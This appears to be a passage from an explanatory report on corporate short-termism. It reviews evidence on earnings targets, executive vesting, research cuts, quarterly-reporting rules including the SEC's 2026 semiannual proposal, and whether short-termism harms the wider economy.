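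Errico and colleagues looked for overcharging, which Stein expected of myopic managers and which does not appear as spending. They estimated each firm's markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. Markups grew by 1.36 percentage points more at firms that just met the forecast than at firms that just missed it. The standard error is 0.63 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to more than 2.5 points. The researchers also analyzed transcripts of earnings calls and found that chief executives of firms that had just met the forecast sounded more downbeat about their customer base two years later. This result measures executives' tone, not how many customers left, and it is based on 1,770 observations, compared with nearly 15,000 for markups.

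The three researchers warn that these comparisons are not causal and that accounting adjustments could explain part of the gap in markups. They use the gap to motivate a model in which managers like running big firms and, left alone, would set prices too low to try to gain customers. Shareholders restrain these managers by punishing missed forecasts. Managers close to the forecast then raise prices, while those far above or below it cut prices to attract customers whom they can charge more later.

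In the estimated model, this pressure raises the average firm's markup by about 0.2 percent, its annual profit by 1.2 percent and its market value by $13.7 million. Consumers pay higher prices but are slightly better off overall, because households receive the extra profits. By these estimates, the average firm does not give up long-run value, so the higher prices are not short-termism in the sense used here. However, this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unsupervised managers charge too little.

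### What happens when the boss's shares vest

A better test needs something that makes a manager care more about the current share price but is otherwise unrelated to her firm's prospects. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen used the dates on which chief executives' shares and options vest, meaning that the executives become free to sell the shares or exercise the options. These dates mostly depend on awards made several years earlier. Share sales would not work for this test, because an executive with private bad news might sell shares and cut investment for the same reason.

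Executives sold more equity when more of their equity vested. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity came with $140,000 of extra equity sales in the same quarter, 16 percent above the average. Growth in research and net capital spending fell at the same time by an annualized 0.2 percent of total assets, or 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets.

Other findings also fit the theory. In quarters when more equity vested, firms were more likely to issue upbeat earnings guidance, and executives' share sales clustered just after the guidance came out. The firms were also more likely to beat the forecast by a narrow margin, but not by a wide one.

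One innocent explanation is that boards may have timed awards to vest when good projects would be running out. They would have had to predict this years in advance and to the quarter, and the results held when the researchers used only awards at least two years old. The other is that executives may normally invest too much, and attention to the share price makes them more careful. In that case one might expect other signs of discipline, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, but the researchers found none. They concede that this test is indirect, because they can see how much a firm invests but not how good the investments are.

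If cutting investment raised the share price by 5 percent, the executive would make only $7,000 more on the additional $140,000 of stock she sells, an amount most chief executives would hardly notice. The measured sales may understate how much vesting changes her concern for the price, since she can also sell in later quarters, but the personal profit looks small for a decision that affects the whole firm.

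Edmans and colleagues cite a study by Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner that found a similar result. A new accounting rule led some firms to let executives' options vest early, and investment at those firms fell. The rule's effective date depended on when a firm's fiscal year ended, so a coincidental shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the fall.

Lower investment does not necessarily mean lost value. Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang (2022) looked for long-run losses from investment decisions distorted by managers' concern for the current stock price. They found some, but Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, describe the estimates as economically modest. This is not a hostile reading, since Fang co-wrote both papers.

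### Do investors punish the cuts?

Tong and Zhang examined firms between 1996 and 2017 that had a clear incentive to cut research spending. Each firm's profit before research spending and tax had fallen since the previous year, but a research cut of 20 percent or less would make up the difference. In 825 cases the firm cut research and matched or beat its previous year's earnings, while in 1,753 cases it did not cut research and fell short.

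Over the five days around the earnings announcement, the cutters' shares fell by 0.8 percent on average, while the other firms' shares rose by 0.5 percent. After the researchers adjusted for earnings surprises, firm size and other announcements made at the same time, the cutters still did worse by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. This suggests that investors looked at more than the headline number. The gap appeared only among firms in which sophisticated investors, measured by the holdings of institutions that do not simply track an index, owned a large part of the firm.

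This seems to support Jensen without refuting Stein, whose model concerns sacrifices that investors cannot see. Nearly all of these firms disclosed their research spending on the day they announced earnings, so investors could see any cuts. A penalty for visible research cuts might even encourage managers to cut training or customer service instead.

The study also cannot establish that the cuts were short-sighted. Some firms will have cut research because their prospects had worsened, and their shares would have fallen anyway. Tong and Zhang acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out such hidden differences between firms. But they find that investors reacted less negatively when a firm had been investing too much, which suggests that investors can distinguish between cuts to some extent.

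Bonuses may explain why a manager would cut research even though doing so lowers her company's share price within the week. Jensen offered this explanation in 1986, and Tong and Zhang found that chief executives who cut research received larger annual bonuses than those who did not. But in the 2003 survey, only 15.6 percent of finance executives agreed that a smooth earnings path appealed to their firm because it raised bonuses, though Graham and colleagues note that people rarely answer candidly about their own pay.

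Other studies of how investors value such cuts disagree. Natalie Mizik, a marketing scholar, found that the stock market does not properly value marketing and research when managers may be cutting them to inflate earnings. *Market Valuation of Decreases in R&D Expenditures* found that large research cuts increased shareholder value over the long run, with no compelling evidence that myopia explained them. But it covered large cuts in general, which firms can make for other reasons, such as abandoning a failing laboratory, so its result is a poor guide to firms that cut research to avoid narrowly missing an earnings target.

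### Research cuts as a signal of health

Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, in a June 2026 version of their paper, offer a reason why a manager might cut good research and still serve her shareholders. Suppose a firm's share price falls and the manager knows that the cause is temporary. Investors do not know this and have little reason to believe her if she tells them, because her evidence concerns growth prospects that outsiders cannot check. She can instead cut research to report higher earnings. A firm with lasting damage would find this expensive to copy, since it starts from lower earnings and would need a deeper cut to report the same figure. Investors can therefore treat the higher earnings as some evidence that the cause is temporary.

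This is closer to Stein's paper on takeovers than to his 1989 model, in which inflated earnings carry no information. The new model also predicts that the strongest firms will not make the cut, because their earnings are convincing enough without it.

To test the idea, the three researchers needed price falls that had nothing to do with the firms. In September 2003, US regulators began investigating several families of mutual funds for letting favored clients trade on unfair terms. Investors pulled their money out, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had no part in the scandal. The larger the stake these funds held in a company, the more likely any fall in its price was to be temporary.

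The researchers followed firms from 2000 to 2006. A stake larger by one standard deviation raised the likelihood that a firm would meet or narrowly beat the forecast by cutting research by 16.4 percentage points, a very large effect given the average likelihood of 11.2 percent. Among firms that beat forecasts by more than three cents a share, exposure was not linked to research cuts, as the theory predicts for firms under little pressure to meet the forecast. The researchers also did not find that exposed firms used accruals more to raise earnings.

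Investors responded well to the cuts only at the more exposed firms. When those firms cut research to reach the forecast, their shares rose more around the announcement and earned higher returns over the next twelve quarters than the shares of comparable firms. This need not conflict with the penalty Tong and Zhang found on average, because investors may welcome a cut from a firm whose price has fallen for no good reason but dislike the same cut from other firms.

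The result undermines a common inference in these studies, that a manager hurt shareholders if her firm cut research spending and just met its forecast. Some of those managers may have been supporting an undervalued share price. The result also suggests another interpretation of the survey, in which an executive who accepts a small loss to avoid alarming investors may be right that doing nothing would cost more.

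But the higher returns do not show that cutting research made the firms more valuable. The researchers chose comparison firms that were more likely to have suffered lasting damage, so the healthier firms could have earned higher returns even without the cuts. A share price that has fallen for a temporary reason also tends to recover by itself.

In the model, the signal works only because the firm loses the return on the research it drops, and the manager still invests less than she would if investors could see the truth. Aghamolla and colleagues also find evidence of ordinary myopia in the same data. When a 2004 rule change forced many mutual funds to disclose their holdings more often, the firms those funds owned became more likely to reach forecasts by cutting research, and the effect of the scandal was stronger at such firms. Pressure from short-term investors thus seems to produce both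 cuts that investors can learn something from and cuts that they can't, and both look the same in the accounts.

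## Does reporting results more often make firms invest less?

A firm's accounts do not show why it cut its spending, so researchers look for changes in the pressure on managers that are unrelated to any one firm's prospects. Changes to the rules on how often companies must report are useful for this, because a regulator or stock exchange picks the date and firms have to follow. Researchers can also use these changes to test the model by Gigler and colleagues, in which frequent reports lead managers to prefer projects that pay off quickly.

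Simpler comparisons are unreliable. Every listed US company must now report quarterly, so there are none that report less often to compare them with. Countries with different reporting rules also differ in taxes, courts and many other ways. Firms that choose to report more often may be past their fastest growth, in which case they would have invested less anyway.

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a rule makes some firms report more often, and their investment falls from 10 percent of assets to 7 percent, while investment at similar firms with an unchanged schedule falls from 8.5 percent to 7.3 percent. Whatever lowered the second group's investment by 1.2 percentage points probably lowered the first group's by the same amount, so the remaining 1.8 points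 are the estimated effect of the rule. The estimate is right only if investment would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

### American firms between 1950 and 1970

US companies adopted quarterly reporting at different times. The New York Stock Exchange began pressing its companies for quarterly reports in the 1920s, and by the mid-1950s about 90 percent of its active domestic companies complied. The American Stock Exchange and the regional exchanges held off until 1962 for fear that firms would leave. The SEC required annual reports from 1934, semiannual ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Each time a new rule forced some firms to report more often, similar firms that already reported quarterly did not have to change.

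In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017) identified 545 cases in which the SEC or the American Stock Exchange pushed a firm to report more often. They paired each firm with one already reporting quarterly, of similar size and in the same broad industry, and followed both for up to five years before and after the change.

Capital spending at the affected firms fell by 1.9 percent of total assets relative to their partners. Growth in net fixed assets, which also counts acquisitions and disposals, fell by 1.5 percent of assets. Firms in the researchers' wider sample spent an average of 8.6 percent of assets a year on capital projects, so a drop of 1.9 points is more than a fifth of average spending. The decline was about as large in the third to fifth years as in the first two.

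Kraft and colleagues found no sign that investment by the two groups was already diverging in the two years before the change. The affected firms had been investing about 1.4 percent of assets more than their partners. That gap disappeared afterwards, as expected if quarterly reports had already been reducing the partners' investment. When the researchers kept only firms affected by the SEC's two mandates, or left out those that switched before the 1970 rule was final, the estimates ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 percent.

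Myopia is a little surprising in investment in factories and machines, because outsiders can see these assets and their cost reduces profit only gradually. Kraft and colleagues wanted to study research spending too, but the figures were missing for over 80 percent of their observations. Their result fits Stein's model less well than the model by Gigler and colleagues, in which investors cannot tell which project a firm chose. If a new plant needs two years to win customers, the firm will report several weak quarters first, and a manager who fears the reaction may never build it.

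### Myopia or discipline

Kraft and colleagues found that the affected firms earned less from each dollar of assets, which suggests that frequent reporting did not simply eliminate wasteful investment. Managers who enjoy running a large firm may invest too much, and frequent reports may help shareholders stop them. If that explained the fall in investment, the firms should have earned more from each dollar of assets.

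| Change relative to matched firms | Years 1–2 | Years 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per dollar of assets | −8 cents (not significant) | −12 cents (10% level) |
| Return on assets | −0.4 points (not significant) | −1.4 points (5% level) |
| Annual sales growth | −4.9 points (10% level) | −5.8 points (5% level) |

Slower sales growth is weak evidence that firms gave up good projects, since a firm that builds less will usually grow less whether or not the projects were good. The fall in return on assets is stronger evidence, because spending less on plant shrinks the firm's assets, which by itself should raise the ratio of profit to assets.

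Kraft and colleagues also estimated how much of an investment's six-year payoff arrives in the first year in each industry. The average was 26 percent. Investment fell by about 3 percent of assets in industries with slower payoffs than the median, but didn't fall significantly in the faster half. Discipline could explain that pattern only if managers had been wasting money mainly on slow projects. The researchers also found no detectable change in holdings that pay off soon, such as inventories, customers' unpaid bills, cash and securities, which myopic managers have no reason to cut.

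The tests favor myopia, but they have weaknesses. The industry estimates of payback are very noisy, with a standard deviation twice the average. The affected firms had also been growing faster and earning more than their partners before the change, and then fell back toward them, as fast-growing firms tend to do with or without new reporting rules. Allowing for firms' age and accumulated profits made little difference to the investment result, which counts against a natural slowdown as the explanation. But two years of parallel movement is a short record, and some of the later decline in performance may have happened anyway.

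Patent data partly make up for the missing research figures. In 2020 Renhui Fu, Arthur Kraft and colleagues reported that US firms produced fewer patents, and less-cited ones, after they began reporting results more often. The study draws on the same historical episode as the investment result, so it does more to extend that result to innovation than to confirm it independently.

Separate evidence comes from a more recent rule change in 2004, when the SEC made US mutual funds publish their holdings every quarter instead of twice a year. Vikas Agarwal, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found in 2018 that innovation then declined at companies in which the affected funds held large stakes. The companies' own reporting schedule had not changed, but fund managers now had to show clients their portfolios more often, which gave them a reason to avoid shares that might look bad for a few quarters.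 The research cuts that Aghamolla and colleagues found after the same rule are consistent with this result.

### Europe and Singapore

In 2004 the European Union adopted a directive that required listed companies to publish interim management statements around the first and third quarters. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal studied what happened in the United Kingdom, using a method like the one Kraft and colleagues used for the United States, but they found no fall in investment.

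The most likely explanation is that these statements contained few numbers. Of the British companies that began issuing them because of the rule, 94 percent only described how business was going, without giving quarterly sales or earnings. European officials had rejected full quarterly accounts because they worried about "short termism and undue pressure by analysts and fund managers". Kraft and colleagues argue that a narrative statement lacks the short-run profit figure that makes a slow project look like a failure. They have an interest in making this argument because it protects their own result, but it follows directly from the theory.

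However, Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues found that European firms covered by the directive did more real earnings management to reach quarterly benchmarks, so even a mostly verbal statement seems to put some pressure on managers. This need not conflict with the steady investment in Britain. A manager who postpones a purchase of laboratory equipment from March to April improves the first quarter's figures without changing the year's total investment. Kraft and colleagues consider such delays less harmful than giving up an investment for good, which is probably right in most cases.

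Britain dropped the requirement in 2014, and Nallareddy and colleagues again found no change in investment. But fewer than one in ten companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. Similarly, when Austria ended a quarterly mandate for companies in the top segment of its stock exchange, "only a handful of firms terminated quarterly reporting entirely", according to a study by Tobias Bornemann and colleagues cited by AFREF, an advocacy group for stricter financial regulation. This fits Edmans, Heinle and Huang's point that investors treat silence as bad news. Because nearly all British companies kept reporting quarterly, we can't learn from the British result how reporting less often affects investment. It is better evidence of what happens when a government makes quarterly reports optional.

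In Singapore, the exchange required quarterly reports from companies with a market value above S$75 million. In a 2019 study, Peter Kajüter, Florian Klassmann and Martin Nienhaus compared firms just above and below this threshold. Such a comparison is more reliable here than it is for earnings targets, because a company has less control over its market value than over whether it beats a forecast by a cent. They found that the requirement lowered the value of these small firms by about 5 percent. This does not necessarily mean the firms invested less, because preparing a report costs a small company nearly as much as a medium-sized one and so uses up a larger share of its resources.

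### Which results apply today

The American firms that Kraft and colleagues studied differ from today's listed companies. Half of the firms in their wider sample had assets of less than about $25 million, perhaps $250 million in today's money. Kraft and colleagues think their estimate may be a lower bound for today, since managers and investors now pay more attention to short-term share prices. But the effect could just as easily be smaller now. An investor in 1960 might have learned little about a small company between its scheduled reports. Today's investors have earnings calls, analysts' notes and prompt disclosure of major events, so one more scheduled report may tell them less.

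Unlike a historical study, a laboratory experiment can hold a firm's prospects fixed. The experiment *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* found a modest effect, which supports the view that frequent reports shorten horizons but gives reason to doubt that they always reduce capital spending by a fifth.

### The proposal to make quarterly reports optional

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with one six-month report on a new Form 10-S. According to Mondaq's *SEC Publishes Proposing Release on Semiannual Reporting*, the new form would contain the same kinds of information as the old one. Companies would still file an annual report and could choose to keep reporting quarterly.

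The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that rigid rules had prevented companies and their investors "from determining for themselves" how often to report. The agency also hopes that less frequent reporting will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. President Trump had already recommended six-month filings. Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the regulator's work, opposed the change. The SEC had asked for views on reporting less often once before, in December 2018. Zach (2026), in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker (S7-26-18)*, counted 89 letters in reply.

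The SEC estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company about $330,000 a year and that one Form 10-S would cost about $132,000, according to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm's review of the proposal and the comments on it. MFA (2026), a trade association for hedge funds and similar investors, summarizes the economic case as annual benefits of about $394 million and annual costs of about $159 million across all companies. If the whole benefit came from cheaper filing, roughly 2,000 companies would have to switch, which is hard to reconcile with how few switched in Britain and Austria.

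Short-termism plays a smaller part in the SEC's case for less frequent reporting than the public debate might suggest. The SEC acknowledges in its proposal that frequent reports can push managers toward near-term results, and supporters say that research-intensive companies would benefit most from reporting less often. But according to Goodwin, the SEC also notes that evidence from the United Kingdom and Singapore suggests reduced reporting has little effect on investment. If the SEC's reading of that evidence is right, less paperwork is a stronger reason for the change than any gain in long-run value.

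### Who objected, and why

MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that more than 170,000 original letters had arrived by August 8, 2026, and that 99.5 percent of them opposed the plan. The letters show how strongly people felt, but they are weak evidence of the rule's likely effects because many followed a template and gave no analysis. Individual investors wrote most of the opposing letters, though professional investors, academics and some companies also opposed the plan.

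The main worry was that ordinary investors would have to wait longer to learn how the business was doing, while insiders already knew. Accountants added that two of the three reviews auditors now carry out during the year would disappear, so mistakes might go unnoticed until the annual audit. The SEC concedes much of this, accepting in its proposal that share prices could stray from fundamental value for longer and that some companies might have to pay more for capital. In an earlier study, Fu, Kraft and Huai Zhang found that the cost of capital fell when American firms began to report more often, which supports the last point. A lower cost of capital should encourage investment, so the fall in investment that Kraft and colleagues found is the net effect after any such benefit.

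Opponents also doubt that quarterly reports are the main cause of short-termism. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, surveyed investors before the proposal came out and reported in its preliminary comment letter that 85 percent thought managers' incentives and pay mattered significantly more for long-term decisions than how often companies report. Investors who receive quarterly information at no charge have a reason to play down its drawbacks. But their answer is consistent with the vesting study by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, in which investment varied with the dates when executives could sell shares, even though all the companies reported quarterly.

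Wharton professors Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert disputed the SEC's weighing of benefits and harms in November, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?* describes one group of academics who favor giving companies the choice, as long as the rules against selective disclosure remain. As the title suggests, companies usually announce their quarterly earnings before they file the Form 10-Q, so abolishing the filing would not by itself eliminate the number that analysts forecast. Vinson & Elkins' *Two Good to Be True?*, a law firm commentary, reports that SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has suggested shortening the form as another way to reduce the burden.

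As of early December 2026, the SEC had not adopted the change, and its page *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) still listed it as a proposed rule. Quarterly reports remain mandatory.

### If the rule passes

Most large companies would probably keep publishing quarterly earnings. Lenders often require quarterly figures, and a company that stopped before its competitors did would invite suspicion. A securities lawyer quoted in Governance Intelligence's *Disclosure shake-up* expects companies to hesitate to stop until their peers do. Vinson & Elkins note that smaller companies are much more likely to report only every six months. The studies give little reason to expect large companies to invest more.

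The small companies that did stop might invest more, and they are closer in size to the firms in the American study, but 1.5 to 1.9 percent of assets is too high a forecast of the increase. That estimate combines moves from annual to semiannual reports with moves to quarterly ones, and the proposal would reverse only the last step. It also comes from firms that were required to change how often they reported. Under an optional rule, some companies would switch because their managers wanted room for slow projects, and others because their managers wanted fewer people checking their figures. An outsider would have trouble telling the two groups apart. Comparing companies that switched with those that stayed quarterly would therefore mix the effect of reporting less often with the managers' reasons for switching, a problem researchers avoided by studying the compulsory changes of 1955 and 1970.

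## Is short-termism large enough to matter for the economy?

Even if quarterly reports or vesting dates make some firms invest less, the country may lose little, because other firms can take up the projects they drop. Many critics believe the damage is much wider. In *Missing the Target*, a review of Mark Roe's book of the same name, Gosling (2022) calls it a well-established story that the stock market makes companies short-sighted and that the economy needs protection from it. Roe, a Harvard law professor, thinks the story is mostly wrong.

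### Forty years of warnings

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Kaplan (2018) observes that critics have accused companies of short-termism for at least 40 years and asks why the damage has not appeared. Firms that skimp on research and equipment should end up with worse products and higher costs, which would lower their profits, but corporate profitability has not eroded.

Kaplan also points to venture capital and to the high prices investors pay for companies without profits. Venture capital funds invest in young private firms that may take a decade to pay off. If listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, these funds would have a strong incentive to fund them.

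The argument from profits works best against critics who say short-termism keeps getting worse. In the earlier example based on Stein's model, the manager's borrowing lowered profit by the same amount every year after the first, so 40 years of such figures would show no decline. Profits can also stay high for other reasons, such as weak competition. Stein also pointed out that investors' patience with start-ups is weak evidence about the pressure on mature firms.

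### What the national figures show

Roe (2020), in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*, reasons that if the critics were right, the harm from short-termism should have grown as its supposed causes grew. The average holding period for shares on the New York Stock Exchange fell from about three years in 1980 to about one year by the turn of the century. Campaigns by activist investors, who buy a stake and press for changes, rose from almost none in the early 1990s to about 300 a year.

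Spending on buildings and equipment fell as a share of US output between 1970 and 2015, but it fell about twice as fast in the other rich countries, most of which depend less on the stock market. American factories were also running at 75 percent of capacity in January 2017, down from 81 percent before the financial crisis, so many firms had little reason to buy more machines.

Research spending rose as a share of output from the late 1970s, even though the government-funded part shrank. Investors were also willing to pay for distant prospects. When Roe wrote, the five most valuable US companies were Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook, and investors were paying about 35 times their combined annual earnings. At an 8 percent cost of capital, a company whose earnings never grew would be worth only 12.5 times earnings, so most of that price was for expected earnings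 growth.

Roe also warns against adding up the results of studies that compare firms. Suppose such a study finds that companies cut research when their shares trade more often. Private firms may hire the scientists they let go, and may do the work better. The finding would still be true of those companies, but the economy would be doing as much research as before.

This is a strong case against the claim that the stock market is crippling the economy. It is a weaker case against the possibility of a moderate loss, because nobody knows how much research or investment there should have been. It is also weak against the possibility of a loss that began long ago, because the last of the reporting rules that Kraft and colleagues studied dates from 1970, when Roe's investment figures begin. Any loss from quarterly reporting would already be included in the first figure.

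Roe accepts that national data could hide some harm but says that people who believe the harm exists have yet to show where it is. Firm-level studies have not settled the matter, and Roe (2022) reviewed the empirical work and found no consensus.

### Do buybacks starve firms of cash?

Critics often cite the money that companies return to shareholders through dividends and buybacks (purchases of their own shares). Between 2007 and 2016, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, paid out $7 trillion this way, or 96 percent of their net income, which seems to leave almost nothing to invest.

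Fried and Wang (2018) show in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* that this figure leaves out the shares companies issue. Suppose a company pays an employee with a new share worth $100, which she sells, and then spends $100 buying a share back. Investors as a group have paid $100 and received $100, and the company has in effect paid a wage, but the usual figures count the $100 as a payout to shareholders. US public companies issued about $2.3 trillion of shares to employees over the decade, with 85 percent going to people below the top executives.

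| 2007–2016 | S&P 500 companies | All US public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends and buybacks | $7.0 trillion | about $8 trillion |
| Shares issued | $3.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Net payouts | $3.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Net payouts as a share of net income | 50% | 41% |

Net payouts are lower for all public companies than for the S&P 500 because smaller companies took in more money from shareholders than they paid out.

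The 41 percent figure may still make firms appear to have had more money to invest than they did. Accountants deduct a share award from income at its value on the day the company grants it, whereas Fried and Wang count the shares at their price on the day the company issues them. If a $40 award is worth $100 when the company issues the shares, and the company buys them back at that price, it has spent $100 in cash, but its net income has fallen by only $40. The calculation would treat the other $60 as still available to invest.

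Cash balances, which do not depend on this method, rose from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion. Investment in research and equipment rose relative to revenue, nearly reaching its level in the late 1990s boom. Borrowing helped pay for all this, though it is unclear how much. Roe calculates that new long-term borrowing more than covered net payouts, while Fried and Wang roughly estimate that money from lenders, after interest, equalled about a third of net payouts.

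Companies in general did not run out of money to invest, and their large cash balances count against the claim that buybacks starve firms. But we can't tell from those balances whether managers are short-sighted or firms have few good projects. The managers in Stein's model cancel good projects even when they have the money to fund them, so cash would pile up in both cases.

### Estimating the cost

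The most thorough attempt to quantify the harm is economist Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023). It starts with about 1,500 US public firms between 1990 and 2018 and compares those that just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that just missed.

| Outcome | Firms that just met the forecast, relative to firms that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 points lower |
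| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in capital spending | 2.0 points lower (not significant) |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that they leave the next year | 2.8 points lower (average 12.3%) |

The pattern fits the accounting rules, which make cutting research and administrative spending the quickest way to raise profit. The drop in patents suggests that firms did less research rather than only relabelling some of it. Managers also had personal reasons to worry about missing a target.

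Terry stresses that these gaps are not causal. We also cannot add them up to get a national total, because a manager who cannot predict her profit exactly may cut research as a precaution and still miss the forecast. If firms that met their forecasts and firms that missed them have both cut research, the gap between them understates the loss. In Terry's model, making managers less certain about their profits shrinks the gap but increases the damage to growth.

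### How firms can gain while the economy loses

To estimate the total, Terry builds a model of the whole economy in which managers like research too much. A big research program brings prestige, so a manager will spend a dollar on research even when it returns a little less than a dollar to the firm. The board responds by penalizing her if profit falls short of the forecast. In a simple version of the model, she keeps adding research until

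value to the firm of the last research dollar = 1 − *φ* + *θf*

Here *φ* is the private benefit she gets from spending another dollar, *θ* is the penalty for missing the forecast, and *f* is how much another dollar of research raises the chance of a miss. Without a penalty, she spends too much. If the board sets the penalty so that *θf* equals *φ*, she stops spending when the last dollar of research returns exactly a dollar, which is best for the firm.

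Terry estimates that *φ* is about 9 cents, so without a penalty the last research dollar would return only about 91 cents. In the full model, the penalty raises that return by an average of 2.4 cents, to about 93 cents. Boards don't make the penalty larger because it also leads managers to cut good research when they expect a narrow miss, based on things they know about this year's profit that analysts don't. Even so, the average firm would be worth about 1.25 percent less without the pressure. That is $189 million for the average firm in the data and $34 million for the median firm.

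Cutting research can hurt the economy even when it benefits shareholders, because a firm does not capture all the benefit of its research. Other firms build on its ideas, and customers get products worth more to them than the price. Suppose a research dollar would return 92 cents to the firm and 50 cents to everyone else. Cancelling it would save the owners 8 cents but cost everyone else 50. A manager who funds such research for prestige therefore benefits the public at her shareholders' expense, and pressure to hit forecasts reduces that public benefit by leading her to cut some of the research.

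In a rough calculation using the model's estimates, removing the pressure would lower the cost of research, as managers perceive it, from about 93.3 to 90.9 cents on the dollar. Managers would do nearly 5 percent more research. In the model, 10 percent more research yields about 4 percent more new products, so this increase would yield about 1.9 percent more. Annual growth would rise from 2 percent to about 2.04 percent. Terry's full model, which also counts the waste from last-minute cuts, gives an increase of 0.047 percentage points.

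That would add only about a quarter of a percent to output after five years, but more than 2 percent after fifty. Terry estimates the welfare gain at 1.1 percent, after allowing for people's preference for consuming sooner. This means people would value the change as much as consuming 1.1 percent more every year.

### How far to trust the estimate

Terry comes close to assuming that the pressure raises firm value. In the model, boards choose the penalty that makes their firms most valuable, and they can choose none, so the pressure cannot lower average firm value. Terry can estimate only how much it helps. If managers instead hit forecasts because they are caught in Stein's trap, the same clustering of profits just above the forecast could mean that shareholders lose. The economy would then lose too, and possibly more.

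The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. Across a dozen versions, short-termism lowers growth by 0.018 to 0.06 percentage points a year and welfare by about 0.4 to 1.5 percent. The estimates fall by half if managers know which projects are better. Adding private firms that face no pressure from forecasts reduces the growth loss only to 0.039 points. But that version fixes the number of private firms in advance, so it doesn't fully test Roe's argument that new ones will appear to do the research that public firms drop.

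The cost is also higher when Terry uses only data from after 2002, when US accounting rules became stricter, possibly because managers who can no longer adjust the books cut research instead. Terry, Toni Whited and Anastasia Zakolyukina study this trade-off in *Information versus Investment* (2023), where rules that prevent misreporting give managers more reason to distort investment.

Early figures from this research still circulate. *The potential costs of "short-termism" to U.S. economic growth* (Bunker 2016) summarizes a draft in which short-termism reduced growth by about 0.1 points and chief executives who missed forecasts lost about 7 percent of their pay. Both figures are roughly twice those in the published paper.

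Terry and Roe disagree less than it may seem. Roe separates decisions that hurt a company's own shareholders in the long run from those that help shareholders and hurt outsiders, as pollution often does, and doubts only that the first kind does great damage. Most of the loss in Terry's model comes from the second kind. A research cut that raises the firm's long-run value is not short-termism as economists usually define it, however much the public loses. Making managers more patient would be an odd remedy for the public's loss. A research subsidy would address that loss more directly, and Terry concludes that pressure to hit forecasts probably increases the subsidy needed.

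### AI spending as a test of patience

The boom in artificial intelligence seems to support the skeptics. Companies have spent enormous sums on data centers whose returns are uncertain and may be years away, and investors have paid high prices for their shares. Investors who always refused to wait for returns would not have supported this spending. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), a Xinhua report, put the chipmaker's quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers.

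But data centers are a poor test of whether managers neglect the future, because outsiders can see them and their cost reduces profit only gradually. Some companies may even be overbuilding to convince investors that they have a future in AI, as Bebchuk and Stole's model would predict. At Alphabet and Meta, founders with extra votes can also ignore shareholders who object.

Investors turned against AI shares in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Either impatience or lower expected profits could cause a fall this large. A payoff due in ten years loses about a quarter of its present value if investors raise their discount rate from 8 to 11 percent, or if they expect the payoff to be a quarter smaller. *Gathering AI storm clouds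 doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), a Reuters report, described worries that even a patient investor could share, about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

The boom is good evidence that investors will pay for distant profits, but neither the boom nor the fall shows whether they value those profits correctly.

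### Losses that national figures cannot reveal

The loss Terry estimates is far too small to see in Roe's charts. Suppose annual growth typically differs from its average by about two percentage points, and each year is independent of the last. Telling average growth of 2 percent from 2.05 percent with reasonable confidence would then take more than 6,000 years of data. National figures can rule out a disaster, but they can't show whether there is a loss as small as the one Terry describes.

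Total research spending can also hide a change in the kind of research firms do. Roe notes that firms could be moving from ambitious projects to small improvements, but says the critics have produced no evidence of it. There is some evidence in a study by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, described in Nintil's *Is there R&D spending myopia?*. They found that company scientists published less between 1980 and 2007 while their firms patented more. But the retreat from research was about as fast at privately held firms, which suggests that the stock market was not the main cause. Universities and start-ups may have taken over some of the work.

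Some long-term spending, such as staff training, hardly appears in the data. Sunil Wahal and John McConnell studied about 2,500 US firms from 1988 to 1994 and found that those with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, spent more on equipment and research. In a passage that Nintil quotes, they concede that they looked at the kinds of investment that are easiest to measure, and that impatient investors may do more harm to staff development and customer loyalty. Even if every company trained its staff slightly too little, the investment figures in national accounts would not show it, because statisticians count research as investment but training as a running cost.

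## What happens inside a firm when pay follows a number?

For most employees, the numbers that affect their pay are targets set by their own managers, such as calls answered or contracts signed. These employees never have to think about analysts' forecasts.

### One bonus for two kinds of work

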